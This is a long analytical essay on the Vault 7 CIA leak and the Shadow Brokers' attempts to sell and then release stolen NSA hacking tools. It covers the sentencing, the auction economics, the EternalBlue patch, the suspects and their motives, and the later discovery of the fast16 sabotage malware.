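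Schulte also understood that publication would make the tools less valuable. In a note quoted by emptywheel, written after he learned he was a suspect, he argued that an intelligence service was very unlikely to leak another country's cyberweapons. They were worth far more while the owner did not know about the loss, because the holder could secretly trace the owner's operations. Schulte had reasons to mislead anyone who read the note, but the argument is sound, and a CIA developer would already have known it before 2016. Someone who wanted money or a foreign government's favour would have had good reason to keep the theft secret. Prosecutors described no attempt to sell the files, and said Schulte wiped his own drives about two weeks after he took them.

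Revenge is therefore the best available explanation, though it comes mainly from his accusers. He might also have told himself that he was serving the public, and people who leak out of anger often justify it with a principle.

Prosecutors asked for life imprisonment. The defence asked for nine years and the probation office recommended 30, according to Lee (2024), a reporter who followed the case. On 1 February 2024 Furman sentenced Schulte to 40 years, with 400 months for the espionage counts and 80 months for the abuse images. In *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called this the longest sentence yet for an unauthorised disclosure of defence information, excluding cases of traditional spying for a foreign state.

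Lee reported in *In Josh Schulte Case Press Won Some CIPA Unsealing Now Electronics Sold* that on 18 July 2025 Furman refused to postpone the forfeiture of Schulte's electronics until a pending appeal was decided. It is unclear whether that appeal also challenges the convictions. As of 2026, Schulte, 38, is serving his sentence at the high-security federal prison in Florence, Colorado.

### Damage to the CIA

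The CIA had to assume that its opponents were reading the manuals. Schneier, in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, cites a Washington Post report that the leak caused the agency to shut down some intelligence operations. The CIA's deputy director told the court that the leak had cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars. Furman mentioned a figure of $300 million at sentencing, and Newsday quotes him as saying, "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage". The CIA supplied these estimates to support a heavy sentence, and outsiders cannot check them because the details are classified.

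The disclosures also endangered people. If a tool worked only when somebody carried it into a building or plugged it into a computer, a foreign security service that found traces of it could ask who had been in the room. Prosecutors said the disclosures put CIA personnel and assets directly at risk, but did not publicly identify anyone who had been harmed. Withholding exploit code did little to reduce this risk, because a good description of a tool may be enough to recognise it.

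### Did withholding the code protect the public?

WikiLeaks' release of Vault 7 compares well with the Hacking Team leak. Criminals could copy Hacking Team's finished Flash exploits within days, but they had to rebuild most of the Vault 7 tools from descriptions, which can take even experienced developers weeks. The NSA's tools, which the Shadow Brokers released in working form in April 2017, did far more damage to bystanders.

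Besides the publisher's caution, the collections differed in how the tools reached their targets. Hacking Team's Flash exploits worked on anyone who opened a malicious web page. Some of the CIA's tools required a person near the target, which makes them close to useless to a criminal who wants to infect thousands of strangers, so publishing Weeping Angel in full would probably not have led to widespread hacking of televisions.

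WikiLeaks may also have lacked the most dangerous material. The CIA task force concluded that WikiLeaks held everything from two parts of the development network, a store of source code and a collaboration site. But it judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which contained the finished versions of the tools, because the folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to smuggle out. The task force's other reason was that WikiLeaks had published older code even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use. That reason is weak, because WikiLeaks had promised not to release usable weapons and so would have avoided the newer versions even if it had them.

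The documents could do harm even without code, because an attacker who has the right command may not need a program. According to Salon's *The CIA's cyber intelligence unit had terrible cybersecurity, inquiry finds* (2020), they revealed a simple command that CIA officers had used to break into Cisco network switches, the devices that connect computers within an organisation.

The code that WikiLeaks did release was probably less dangerous than an exploit. Shaun Nichols, a journalist at The Register cited by Help Net Security, thought malware writers could adapt Hive but already had plenty of other examples to copy. Hive was useful mainly to attackers who could already get into computers and wanted to stay hidden, so it was more useful to a competent spy than to an ordinary criminal.

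A larger uncertainty is what happened to the code that WikiLeaks kept. emptywheel notes that most of the stolen source code has never been publicly accounted for, and suspects that WikiLeaks may have shared some of it selectively. There is no public proof of this, but WikiLeaks' promise covered only what it published. A copy shared privately with a hostile state would have given that state the advantage Schulte described in his note, without any visible outbreak of attacks.

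To measure how much harm WikiLeaks prevented, a researcher would need to know which working exploits it held and how many of the flaws were still unpatched in March 2017, and to trace later attacks back to the release. Tracing is difficult when an attacker has borrowed an idea from a manual and written new code. WikiLeaks and the CIA have kept most of the necessary information secret. WikiLeaks's restraint very likely spared some people from attack, but the public evidence cannot show whether it prevented a disaster or a modest amount of ordinary crime.

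## August 2016 to January 2017: the Shadow Brokers try to sell the NSA's tools

In August 2016 WikiLeaks had the CIA's files but had not yet announced them. That month a previously unknown group, the Shadow Brokers, publicly offered to sell hacking tools stolen from the NSA, so the NSA could also see the offer. Over the next five months the group tried an auction, an appeal for contributions and a price list for single tools. It took in about 10 bitcoin, then worth less than $10,000.

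### The free sample

On 13 August the group posted links to two encrypted archives. It gave away the password to the first and said the winner of an auction would get the key to the second. It claimed to have taken the files from the Equation Group, Kaspersky's name for a very skilled hacking team that most experts believed was part of the NSA. According to Engadget's *Untangling the NSA's latest alleged embarrassment*, the notice had been online for two days before the security researcher Mikko Hypponen drew attention to it on Twitter.

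The free archive held almost 300 megabytes of exploits, implants and scripts for firewalls, the devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Most of the files were at least three years old, and the newest dated from October 2013. At first nobody outside the NSA could be sure they were real. Rash (2016) suggested in *Shadow Brokers' Claim of NSA Server Breach Hard to Verify* that someone might have collected suspicious-looking code to make easy money.

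Kaspersky compared the files with Equation Group malware it had already studied. Both used RC5 and RC6, published encryption methods that any programmer can use. These methods normally add a fixed number, but the Equation Group's programs subtracted the negative of that number, which gives the same result. *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware*, on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, reported that more than 300 files in the free archive contained the same subtraction, and that Kaspersky had seen this variant only in Equation Group malware. A reader commented below the article that GCC, a common program for turning source code into software, makes this kind of substitution automatically. If so, the variant is less distinctive than Kaspersky thought.

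Better evidence came from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had given to journalists. One was a top-secret draft manual with instructions for NSA operators to use a particular 16-character string with a program called SECONDDATE, which diverts a target's web browser to an NSA server that tries to infect the computer. The Intercept's *The NSA Was Hacked, Snowden Documents Confirm* (2016) reported that the same string appeared in 14 of the leaked files. Nobody had published the manual before, so a forger would have needed access to secret NSA documents to know the string.

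The makers of the firewalls had already confirmed that the exploits used real flaws when The Intercept published this on 19 August. Cisco (2016) learned of the files on 15 August and found that one exploit, EXTRABACON, used a flaw unknown to the company in every version of its ASA firewall software. An attacker needed access to the part of the network used to manage the firewall, and had to know a setting that works like a password. When a Cisco engineer tried the exploit on a newer model, the firewall crashed. Cisco had begun releasing patches by 24 August. It had fixed the flaw used by a second exploit years earlier, in 2011. Another manufacturer, Fortinet, also warned its customers, according to eWeek's *Cisco, Fortinet Warn of Shadow Brokers' Zero-Day Flaw Risks*.

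The sample also helped people find flaws it did not directly exploit. While studying a leaked tool for an old Cisco firewall, Cisco's researchers found a related flaw in products the company still supported, and announced it in September. Attackers could have done the same research, and some were already using the leaked exploits shortly after the release, according to a round-up on the mailing list BreachExchange.

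The group had therefore proved that it had NSA tools, but had given away valuable exploits to do so. Alex Rice of HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report software flaws, said governments might have paid six figures or more for each exploit in the sample. The firm Risk Based Security estimated that honest buyers would have paid between $200,000 and $1 million for the leaked attacks, according to Engadget.

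### An auction in which the losers also paid

To bid for the second archive, a buyer had to send bitcoin to a public address. The highest bidder would receive the key, and the losers would not get their money back. The group's answer to why anyone should trust it was "No trust, risk." Sophos (2016) noted that the auction had no closing date and that the group had described the archive's contents only as "better than stuxnet", the malware that had sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.

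Security Affairs called this an "all-pay auction", in which every bidder pays but only one wins. This format discourages high bids. A bidder who thinks an archive is worth $1 million and expects a one in ten chance of winning would lose money on average by bidding more than $100,000. If the bidder also thinks the seller has only a 50% chance of delivering, the limit falls to $50,000. In this auction, bidders could not estimate their chances at all, because a rival could add money at any time and the group could leave the auction open forever.

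The group also promised to publish more files of the "same quality" for everyone if the bids reached one million bitcoin in total. That was about one fifteenth of all the bitcoin in circulation, and more than half a billion dollars, according to WGBH's *Shadow Brokers Claim to Have Hacked the NSA's Hackers* (2016). The million bitcoin was the threshold for this free release, though many reports treated it as the asking price. The terms Sophos listed included no minimum bid. Other reports gave the price as $1 million. That figure probably came from a later question-and-answer post, where the group named that sum, according to Flashpoint.

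By the afternoon of 16 August the group had received about 1.6 bitcoin, nearly all of it from a single payment of 1.5 bitcoin, worth about $850. Anyone could have taken the lead for less than $1,000, but hardly anyone tried. On 1 October the group complained that people were interested in the free files but not the auction, according to Motherboard's *‘Shadow Brokers’ Whine That Nobody Is Buying Their Hacked NSA Files*. By then it had received 1.76 bitcoin.

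### Asking the public for 10,000 bitcoin

In mid-October the group cancelled the auction without naming a winner. It offered instead to publish the password once it received 10,000 bitcoin, about $6.4 million, at the same address. "Sharing risk. Sharing reward. Everyone winning," it wrote, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *The Shadow Brokers is now crowdfunding release of NSA hacking tools* (2016).

This removed the risk of losing to a higher bidder, but also an attacker's main reason to pay. A spy agency or criminal that paid would have been buying the tools for all its rivals and for the companies that would patch the flaws. Those companies had more reason to want a public release, but each could wait for someone else to pay, and contributing meant giving money to thieves. By then the group had raised only about two bitcoin, almost all of it during the auction.

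### The server list and the US election

On 31 October the group published a list of computers that it said the Equation Group had broken into. It claimed that the NSA had then used them to attack other networks, which would have made the attacks appear to come from the computers' owners. Hackett (2016) reported in *NSA-Hacking ‘Shadow Brokers’ Reveal Spy-Penetrated Networks* that the list included universities and email providers in China, and computers in Iran, Russia, Pakistan, India and South Korea. Flashpoint dated the operations to between 2000 and 2010.

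The list was little use for breaking into computers, but the victims on it could check old records for signs of NSA attacks. Schneier (2016) noted in *Another Shadow Brokers Leak* that one apparent target, hacked in 2000, was the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. He had assumed that the group released all its material in August, but now expected more releases.

In the same post, the Shadow Brokers attacked US spy agencies and the media and commented on the presidential election, which was eight days away. They also requested more money and asked readers, "How bad do you want it to get?" *Motivation(s), Goals(s)*, a study of the group by the independent analyst SwitHak, reports that an earlier message had promised a leaked conversation between Bill Clinton and Loretta Lynch, the US attorney general. Critics had accused Lynch of a conflict of interest for meeting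 Clinton on a plane while her department was investigating his wife's emails.

These posts kept the group in the news, and it later described its political talk and free releases as marketing. The posts would also have suited someone who mainly wanted to embarrass the United States. They were a poor way to attract a customer who wanted to use the tools quietly.

### Selling the tools one by one

On 14 December a blogger using the name Boceffus Cleetus drew attention to a website that listed the group's tools for sale individually. The site was on ZeroNet, a network that spreads copies of websites across its users' computers, so no central host can take a site down. Each tool cost 1 to 100 bitcoin ($780 to $78,000), and the whole collection cost 1,000 bitcoin, according to Security Affairs' *The Shadow Brokers are offering the NSA arsenal for direct sale*.

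Visitors could download screenshots and sample files for each tool. One file had a digital signature from the same key the group had used in August, which was good evidence that the site was genuine. The signature was apparently dated 1 September. If that date is right, the group had prepared at least some of this material less than three weeks after the auction opened, then waited more than three months to offer the tools individually.

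On 8 January 2017 the group advertised a separate set of tools for Windows. It asked for 750 bitcoin for the set, about $607,500 according to Tripwire (2017), or between 10 and 250 bitcoin for single items. One of the most expensive appeared to be a zero-day for Server Message Block (SMB), the system Windows computers use to share files over a network. But according to the security researcher Jake Williams, cited in Dark Reading's *Shadow Brokers Offers Database Of Windows Exploits For Sale*, there was little information apart from a screenshot of names and prices, and no indication of which exploit contained the zero-day.

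The listing was still specific enough to worry defenders. Security Affairs reported that the US government's computer emergency team published advice on securing SMB in response to the reports.

Four days after announcing the Windows sale, the group said it was leaving. "Continuing is being much risk and bullshit, not many bitcoins," it wrote in a message quoted in Motherboard's *NSA Exploit Peddlers The Shadow Brokers Call It Quits*. It insisted that it had only wanted money, which many observers doubted. As it left, it gave away 58 Windows hacking tools, according to IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers abandon NSA cyberweapons sale publicly leaking hacking tools*. At least one was an implant that Kaspersky had already described in 2015. The group still offered to sell the Windows set to a buyer for 750 bitcoin, or to give the public the password to both the Linux and the Windows tools for 10,000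 bitcoin.

### How much money the group received

Later accounts put the group's income at about 1.7, 2 or 10.5 bitcoin. Each figure is right for a different date, since reporters could look up the total in Bitcoin's public record of payments whenever they wrote about the sale. The 10.5 figure comes from Motherboard's *Follow the Bitcoin From the Shadow Brokers NSA Hacking Tool Auction* (2017), written when somebody emptied the wallet after the WannaCry outbreak.

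| Date | Total received (bitcoin) | Approximate value at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2016 | 1.6 | $900 | Sophos |
| 1 October 2016 | 1.76 | $1,082 | Motherboard |
| 31 October 2016 | just over 2 | $1,400 | Hackett |
| 12 January 2017 | about 10 | $7,800 | Motherboard |
| After WannaCry, 2017 | 10.5 | $24,000 | Motherboard |

Nearly all of the increase from 2 to 10 bitcoin came from a single payment. On 4 January 2017 somebody sent the group about $9,000, the largest amount it had received, according to CyberScoop's *Someone bid $9,000 worth of bitcoin for supposed NSA exploits* (2017). This was roughly eight bitcoin at that week's prices. Nobody has publicly explained who sent it or what they expected to get. The increase to $24,000 was mostly due to the rising price of bitcoin.

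Hackett counted 69 bids by the end of October, but many were probably not serious. Some tiny payments appeared to be linked to bitcoin that the US government had seized from Silk Road, an online drug market. ZDNet's *Seized Silk Road wallet payments in Shadow Brokers exploit auction come under scrutiny* quotes an executive who thought these payments were spam, because people like to send small sums to famous addresses and the same person was sending them to both the Silk Road wallet and the auction wallet.

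The public sale clearly failed, but a secret sale remains possible because the record covers only one wallet. A buyer who negotiated privately could have paid to another address or in another currency, and neither side would have had much reason to announce it.

### Why serious buyers stayed away

The sale failed only partly because the high prices put some buyers off. In August a bidder could have taken the lead with less than $1,000. By December the entire collection cost $780,000, which a government that believed the offer could have afforded. That price was within the range that Risk Based Security had estimated for the free sample alone.

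A bigger problem was that the group, like anyone selling stolen copies, could not guarantee that a buyer would be the only one to have them. Fortune (2016) reported that WikiLeaks also claimed to have the archive. Radware's *The Shadow Brokers went dark, the NSA weakened and exposed* argued that governments would not want second-hand tools. This is a security company's opinion, and a rival state might still have paid for the tools to improve its own defences. But every new advertisement reduced their value for attack. The January list showed the NSA which Windows tools it had lost, so it could warn Microsoft. emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017) calculated that the agency had at least 96 days to do so before the group released the tools for free.

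Buyers also had no guarantee that they would receive anything. The free sample showed that the group had once obtained NSA tools, but not that the second archive contained more of them. Schneier guessed in 2016 that it was "random nonsense" and that the auction was a publicity stunt. He admitted in *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools* (2017) that he had been wrong about the archive. But a buyer in 2016 could not have known that, and would have had to pay an anonymous seller in advance, in a currency where only the recipient can refund a payment. The auction terms did not provide for a trusted third party to hold the money until the buyer had checked the files.

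Paying also attracted attention, because anyone could watch the wallet. Softpedia reported that Hypponen told the BBC he had set up an alarm on it. A bitcoin address does not contain its owner's name, but investigators can sometimes trace the money back to an exchange that knows who its customers are. An experienced buyer might have hidden the trail, but buying from a discreet broker would have been easier.

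Buyers who used the tools also risked detection. Naked Security's *No-one wants to buy the Shadow Brokers’ stolen NSA tools* (2016) cites a September 2016 Reuters report that the NSA had adjusted its sensors to detect use of the tools, particularly by China or Russia. A spy who used one might have revealed an entire operation to the NSA. Radware also suggested, without offering evidence, that the files could contain hidden tracking code, which a careful buyer would have had to spend time checking for.

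Caution about the archive in the original auction turned out to be sensible. When the group released the key in April 2017, many of the exploits appeared to be old and already public, and Malwarebytes' *ShadowBrokers fails to collect 1M bitcoins* (2017) said it was hard to see how the contents justified the price. Some of the exploits might still have worked on outdated systems. The Windows tools on sale in January were far more dangerous, but a buyer had no reliable way to know that from the list.

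## April 2017 and after: the free release and the search for the Shadow Brokers

The Shadow Brokers announced in January 2017 that they were leaving, but in April they returned with two large, free releases of NSA tools. On 8 April they published the password to the archive they had tried to auction the previous August. On 14 April they gave away the Windows tools they had offered in January for 750 bitcoin.

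The password came with a message to President Donald Trump, written in the group's usual broken English. It accused him of abandoning his voters and objected to the missile strike he had just ordered on a Syrian airfield that Russian forces also used. The group denied being Russian, arguing that US government reports on Russian hacking would have mentioned the group if it were. The archive's tools, many of them old, included some for attacking mail servers.

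The release of 14 April was much more dangerous. Its best-known exploit, EternalBlue, used a flaw in SMB, the Windows file-sharing system, to take over a computer across a network without its user doing anything. EternalBlue then loaded DoublePulsar, an implant that could bring in more spyware and stayed in the computer's memory until the machine was restarted. The release also included FuzzBunch, a control program that ran the attack after the operator entered a target and chose an exploit. Anyone could now download this NSA program, which offered a convenience similar to the one Hacking Team's customers had paid for.

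A separate set of files documented an NSA operation against SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, Schneier describes these files as an NSA analyst's working directory. He points out that the group removed nothing from its releases, whereas journalists had edited Snowden's documents and WikiLeaks had taken some care with the CIA's.

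### The patch came a month earlier

Some researchers thought at first that the group had released a collection of Windows zero-days. Microsoft announced within hours that it had already patched most of the flaws. It had issued the patch for EternalBlue on 14 March, exactly one month before the release.

Microsoft usually credits whoever reports a flaw, but it credited nobody for the SMB flaw. In May 2017 the Washington Post reported, citing officials, that the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft. Schneier writes that the agency alerted Microsoft months in advance. The date of the warning is not public. The most likely trigger was the price list of 8 January, which named the Windows tools 65 days before the patch came out. Microsoft postponed its whole February batch of updates, blaming a last-minute problem, and some observers suspected it was still working on the SMB fix.

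Schneier wondered whether the NSA had been eavesdropping on the thieves, because an agency that finds a compromised server learns only what a thief could have taken from it. Eavesdropping remains possible, but the January list could explain the NSA's knowledge without it. The NSA may also have acted earlier, after the first release in August 2016 showed that somebody had its tools.

The warning must have prevented a lot of harm. Without it, EternalBlue would have been a zero-day when the group released it, and every Windows computer with the flaw would have been exposed until Microsoft wrote a patch. But many owners had not installed Microsoft's patch by May, when WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread.

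### A subscription service, then silence

Days after the WannaCry outbreak, the Shadow Brokers announced a "Data Dump of the Month" for paying members. According to Schneier, the group offered unreleased NSA attack tools and threatened to publish them if nobody paid. It said it might have exploits for web browsers, phones and network equipment, as well as data stolen from banks and from the nuclear and missile programmes of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

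The first month cost 100 Zcash, worth more than $20,000. Zcash is a digital currency that can hide who paid whom and how much, so subscribers had less reason to fear exposure than bidders in the bitcoin auction. But every subscriber would get the same tools, which made the offer unattractive to attackers and more interesting to defenders. Two security researchers began raising money for a subscription so they could warn the makers of the affected software, then dropped the plan for legal reasons.

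In September 2017 the group released the manual for UNITEDRAKE, an NSA implant, but no more working exploits appeared in public. The group stopped posting that autumn, perhaps because it had nothing valuable left, feared arrest, or had found private buyers. No public evidence settles why it stopped, and it is also unclear what subscribers received.

### Where the files came from

In August 2016 many experts thought the group had broken into a staging server, a computer on the open internet with no visible link to the NSA, where the agency's hackers leave the tools they need during an operation. The first release fitted this idea well, because it was a set of firewall tools from 2013 that an operator might have wanted to keep there. That September, Reuters reported that an NSA operative had left tools on a remote computer about three years earlier and had told the agency soon afterwards.

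One careless operator could account for the first release, but probably not for all of them. Schneier noted that the Windows tools lacked the identifying information found in the firewall and mail server files, and might be about a year older. The SWIFT files seemed to come from an internet-connected computer inside the NSA. He concluded that the material almost certainly came from several places in the agency.

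#### Harold Martin

Harold Martin worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and supported Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit, from 2012 to 2015. FBI agents searched his home in Maryland on 27 August 2016, two weeks after the Shadow Brokers' first post. Investigators believed he had taken around 50 terabytes of data.

A judge's ruling from December 2018 shows why the FBI had been in a hurry. Hours before the Shadow Brokers advertised the NSA's files, somebody used a Twitter account that investigators linked to Martin to send messages requesting a meeting and saying "shelf life, three weeks". The timing is striking, but the meaning of the phrase is unclear. Politico later reported that the recipients were researchers at Kaspersky, who passed the messages on to the NSA.

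Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to one count of keeping national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Prosecutors did not accuse him of giving files to anybody. Packt's *Pandora's box busts open*, a passage from a book on computer security, notes that nobody substantiated the claims linking him to the leaks and that the group kept posting after his arrest. The later messages carried the same digital signature as the earlier ones, so Martin can't have been the only publisher.

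Martin could still have been the source. Schneier suggests that he might have given the files to the Shadow Brokers, or that somebody might have hacked him. If he was hacked, the thief would not have needed a government's skills, because Martin had already carried the files out of the NSA, which was the difficult part.

#### Nghia Pho

Nghia Pho, a TAO developer, took classified material home between 2010 and 2015. He pleaded guilty in December 2017 to keeping national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to five and a half years in prison in September 2018. The charge did not involve passing the material to anyone.

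Somebody may have taken the material from Pho. In October 2017 American newspapers reported that Russian government hackers had obtained NSA files from an employee's home computer, with the help of the Kaspersky antivirus software installed on it. Pho fits the description of that employee. Kaspersky denied helping any government. It said that its software had found Equation Group malware on such a computer in 2014 and had automatically uploaded an archive for analysis, which the company then deleted. It added that the computer had also been infected through a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, so others could have accessed it.

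Pho may also be the second leaker whom Schneier discussed in May 2017, before Pho's name was public. An official had told the Washington Post about a TAO employee who had stolen hacking tools, a theft the agency discovered in summer 2015. The official said investigators did not think this person had shared the material with another country. Schneier replied that this was not the same as knowing that the person had not.

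Based on the dates, either man could have been the source of files from 2013. But prosecutors have not published a list of what each man took, so outsiders cannot compare those files with the ones the Shadow Brokers released.

#### An insider nobody has identified

According to a November 2017 New York Times report, relayed in Sophos' *Shadow Brokers cause ongoing headache for NSA* (2017), the FBI and the NSA's counterintelligence staff still did not know after 15 months of investigation whether they were dealing with a hack, most likely by Russia, an insider's leak, or both. The authorities had arrested three employees since 2015 for taking classified files, and officials feared that at least one other leaker was still working at the agency.

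The group seemed to know the NSA from the inside. In April 2017 it publicly named Jake Williams, the researcher who had commented on its January price list, as a former member of the agency's hacking unit. Williams had kept that part of his career private, but later confirmed it. Either an old colleague or an outsider with enough stolen files could have identified him, since many of the files the group published contained operational notes and other identifying details.

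Schneier doubted that a foreign government would have published the files while its own spy was still at the NSA, because future recruits would see that it had sacrificed a spy and would refuse to work for it. He reasoned that if a spy was involved, that person had probably been arrested by August 2016. This argument doesn't apply to an insider who acted alone.

As of October 2026, US prosecutors had not publicly charged anyone with being one of the Shadow Brokers. Dave Aitel, a computer scientist who used to work at the NSA, said in 2019 that he did not know whether anyone other than the Russians knew who was responsible, or even whether it was the Russians.

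### Did they want money?

The Shadow Brokers always said they wanted money, and their handling of the Windows tools is consistent with that. They tried to sell the tools in January. The tools lost most of their value when Microsoft patched the flaws in March, and the group gave them away in April. A seller who no longer expected to sell the tools might release them for free, if only to advertise the next offer, and the group's subscription service followed within weeks.

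Nearly everything else about the sales was poorly suited to making money, and Fortune reported in August 2016 that most people considered the auction a clever ploy for attention. Using the tools in their own attacks was the other obvious way to profit, but Security Outlines' *Unveiling the Mystery Behind One of the Most Sophisticated Hacker Groups* observes that the Shadow Brokers are not known to have done so.

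Money was probably a pretext or a secondary aim, though the Shadow Brokers could have been incompetent criminals. Someone who had stumbled on Martin's files, with no contacts in the exploit trade and no safe way to approach a broker, might have tried an auction like this. But that person would also have had to stay hidden from the NSA and the FBI for years, which suggests more competence than the sales did.

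### Schneier's case for a state

In his essay of May 2017, Schneier tried to identify the group by elimination, starting with whistleblowers. Snowden and Chelsea Manning, a US soldier who gave military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks, had collected files for a time and then released them immediately. The Shadow Brokers' material dated from about 2013, so a whistleblower would have had to hold it for three years. Whistleblowers also want the public to see what a government is doing and to whom, but most of this material was exploit code. Schneier acknowledged that the SWIFT files recorded a real operation, and that the rest showed the NSA hoarding flaws it could have helped to fix.

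He next ruled out hackers who had found the tools by chance, because they too would have had to wait three years while in danger from every intelligence service that wanted the files. Ordinary criminals would have used the exploits to make money.

That left governments, and the one responsible had to be able to hack the NSA and willing to publish everything. Schneier thought that Israel and France were capable but would not risk angering the United States, and that North Korea and Iran probably lacked the ability. China was capable and possibly willing, but it was trying to improve relations with Washington at the time, which left only Russia.

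This argument relies heavily on the three-year wait and assumes that the thief and the publisher were the same. If somebody got the files from Martin or Pho in 2016, that person did not wait at all. Schneier himself suggests that a random hacker might have found Martin's files, which brings back a possibility he had ruled out a few paragraphs earlier. The argument about whistleblowers also does not account for insiders who are simply angry. Schulte leaked mostly technical material from the CIA, and revenge is the best explanation.

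### A Russian warning to Washington

The case for Russia rests on timing as well as elimination. The first release came in August 2016, when the Obama administration was considering how to respond to the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee, which it suspected Russia of organising. Snowden wrote on Twitter that circumstantial evidence indicated Russian responsibility. He thought the release was probably a warning that somebody could prove the United States was behind attacks launched from the compromised server. Schneier also guessed at the time that Russia was warning Washington to think about what Russia knew before imposing sanctions.

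The timing of the group's later actions gives this theory some support. On 29 December 2016, President Obama imposed sanctions on Russia and expelled 35 of its diplomats, and ten days later the group advertised the Windows tools. It released the auction archive just after the United States bombed an airfield used by Russian forces.

But the group posted a dozen or more times in a year full of disputes between Russia and the United States, so some posts would have coincided with a dispute by chance. The group had begun selling tools individually on 14 December, before the sanctions, and had apparently prepared some of that material by early September. After the sanctions it announced its retirement, which does not look like carrying out a threat. The message of 8 April could also have come from an American who had supported Trump and felt let down, as it claimed.

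A more basic difficulty, which Schneier raised himself, is that a government could have used these tools secretly to detect NSA hacking at home and to attack other countries, and publishing them ended both advantages. Schulte made a similar point in his note. Schneier thought the group's apparent indifference to this loss pointed to a lone hacker or a small group without a strategy, which contradicted the conclusion he had just reached.

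One reply is that the secret was worth less than it seemed. If the Reuters report is right, the NSA had known since about 2013 that some of its tools were exposed, and had been watching for anyone who used them. Russia could have suspected this and decided that the tools were too risky to use. This reply is stronger for the Windows tools released in April 2017, because Microsoft had patched the flaws a month before and the NSA knew the tools had been stolen. It is weaker for August 2016, when the firewall exploit EXTRABACON was still a working zero-day, and for the theory to hold, Russia must have given that exploit up to send a message.

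Governments do sometimes make that kind of trade. Russia could have studied the tools for three years and secured its own computers against them, and it would have kept that benefit after publication. It would have given up only the chance to use the exploits itself, and it presumably had others. In return, the NSA had to replace its tools, repair its relations with American technology companies and search its own staff for a traitor. If Russia's stock of exploits overlapped little with the NSA's, which Ablon and Bogart's figures suggest is possible, the exchange favoured Russia.

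The tools' age alone does not explain why a holder would give them away. De Tomas Colatin records in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* that people soon adapted EXTRABACON to work on newer Cisco software, even though the material apparently dated from 2013. A government with skilled programmers could have done the same in private.

### A grievance inside the NSA

The journalist James Bamford and the security researcher Matt Suiche suspected an insider, possibly someone assigned to TAO. This would explain the group's knowledge of Williams, the files that seemed to come from an internal computer, and its familiarity with American films and politics. An aggrieved employee would also care less than a government about wasting good exploits.

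The group's English has encouraged this theory, because it was ungrammatical but full of American references. O'Brien (2019), in *The Shadow Brokers*, examined the 89 lines of the first post, which ended with a line from a Batman film, and found that the errors were quite regular. The author never used "a" or "an", left out every apostrophe, and wrote three quarters of the sentences in the simple present tense. A native speaker could have followed a few rules like these to disguise an ordinary style, but someone with limited English might also stick to the simplest tense. O'Brien, who says she is not an expert in linguistic profiling, drew no conclusion about who wrote the post.

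An insider would have been taking a great risk, because the NSA could recognise its own files and question everybody who had handled them, as Schneier pointed out. Yet the group kept posting for more than a year. The delay until 2016 is also hard to explain if the insider was angry in 2013. It makes more sense if the person left the agency around 2013 with a copy of the files and fell out with it later, or did not mean to publish them until something changed in 2016. Nobody has produced evidence of such a person despite years of searching, which counts somewhat against the theory.

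### The wish to embarrass the NSA

Whoever the Shadow Brokers were, they seem to have enjoyed humiliating the NSA. They mocked it in their posts, exposed its victims, named one of its former hackers and spread their releases over eight months, which kept the story in the news. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the disclosures had been catastrophic for the agency. According to Sophos, the group made the agency's tools useless to it and weakened its reputation for keeping secrets but, unlike Snowden, did not expose illegal surveillance.

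This motive explains more of the group's conduct than money does, including the free releases, which did little for sales. It also does not depend on a government being involved or on a particular political event. But Russian intelligence, an angry former employee and a hacker with a political dislike of American spies would all have had it, so it hardly helps to identify anyone.

The public evidence suggests that the publisher was more likely trying to harm the NSA than to get rich. Russia is the most plausible suspect, since it had the ability and the motive, and may have had access through Pho's computer. But much of the case against Russia is circumstantial, and any evidence the US government holds is not public. It is also possible that Russian intelligence stole the files and someone else published them, or the reverse.

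The group showed little concern for bystanders in either case. It named its Windows tools three months before releasing them, which gave Microsoft time to prepare, but the list was an advertisement, and the group never described it as a warning. When it published the exploits, it must have known that criminals would have them within hours. Publishing only the operational records and screenshots would have embarrassed the NSA almost as much.

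### A clue to older sabotage

The April 2017 release also helped historians of computer espionage. It included parts of an NSA project called Territorial Dispute, which helped the agency's hackers recognise when another country, or a friendly service, had reached a computer before them. One file listed the names of drivers, low-level programs with the deepest access to a machine, and marked which ones operators should treat as friendly and which were a reason to pull back. Unlike the others, the entry for a driver called "fast16" read "Nothing to see here – carry on", and for nine years nobody outside the agency could explain it.

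Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found the answer while searching old malware for early uses of Lua, a small programming language that several advanced spying tools have relied on. One file from August 2005 contained both Lua and a leftover path from its makers' computer that ended in the name fast16. That path led them to the driver itself, compiled a month earlier. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) reports that somebody had uploaded the first file to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, nearly a decade before, and that almost no antivirus program recognised it as malicious.

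The fast16 malware was built to make certain engineering programs produce slightly inaccurate results. As Windows loaded these programs from disk, fast16 altered their instructions in memory. An engineer might catch such an error by repeating the calculation on another computer, so fast16 also spread across the local network through weak passwords to make the second computer give the same wrong answer.

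The researchers could not identify every target. The closest matches were three software packages from the mid-2000s for structural engineering, crash simulation and modelling water movement. SecurityWeek notes evidence that Iran used one of them, LS-DYNA, in its nuclear weapons programme, which the United States and Israel later attacked with Stuxnet. Paganini (2026), in *Fast16*, writes that the United States may have developed the malware. The leaked list is only weak evidence for this. It shows that the NSA knew the driver's name and did not want its operators to worry about it, which would also be true if an ally had written it.

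SentinelLABS considers fast16 the first known operation of its kind, at least five years older than Stuxnet. Without the leak, the name in the old file would have meant nothing to the people who found it. But the useful part of the leak was a text file, and researchers would have learned just as much about fast16 if the Shadow Brokers had published that file without EternalBlue.

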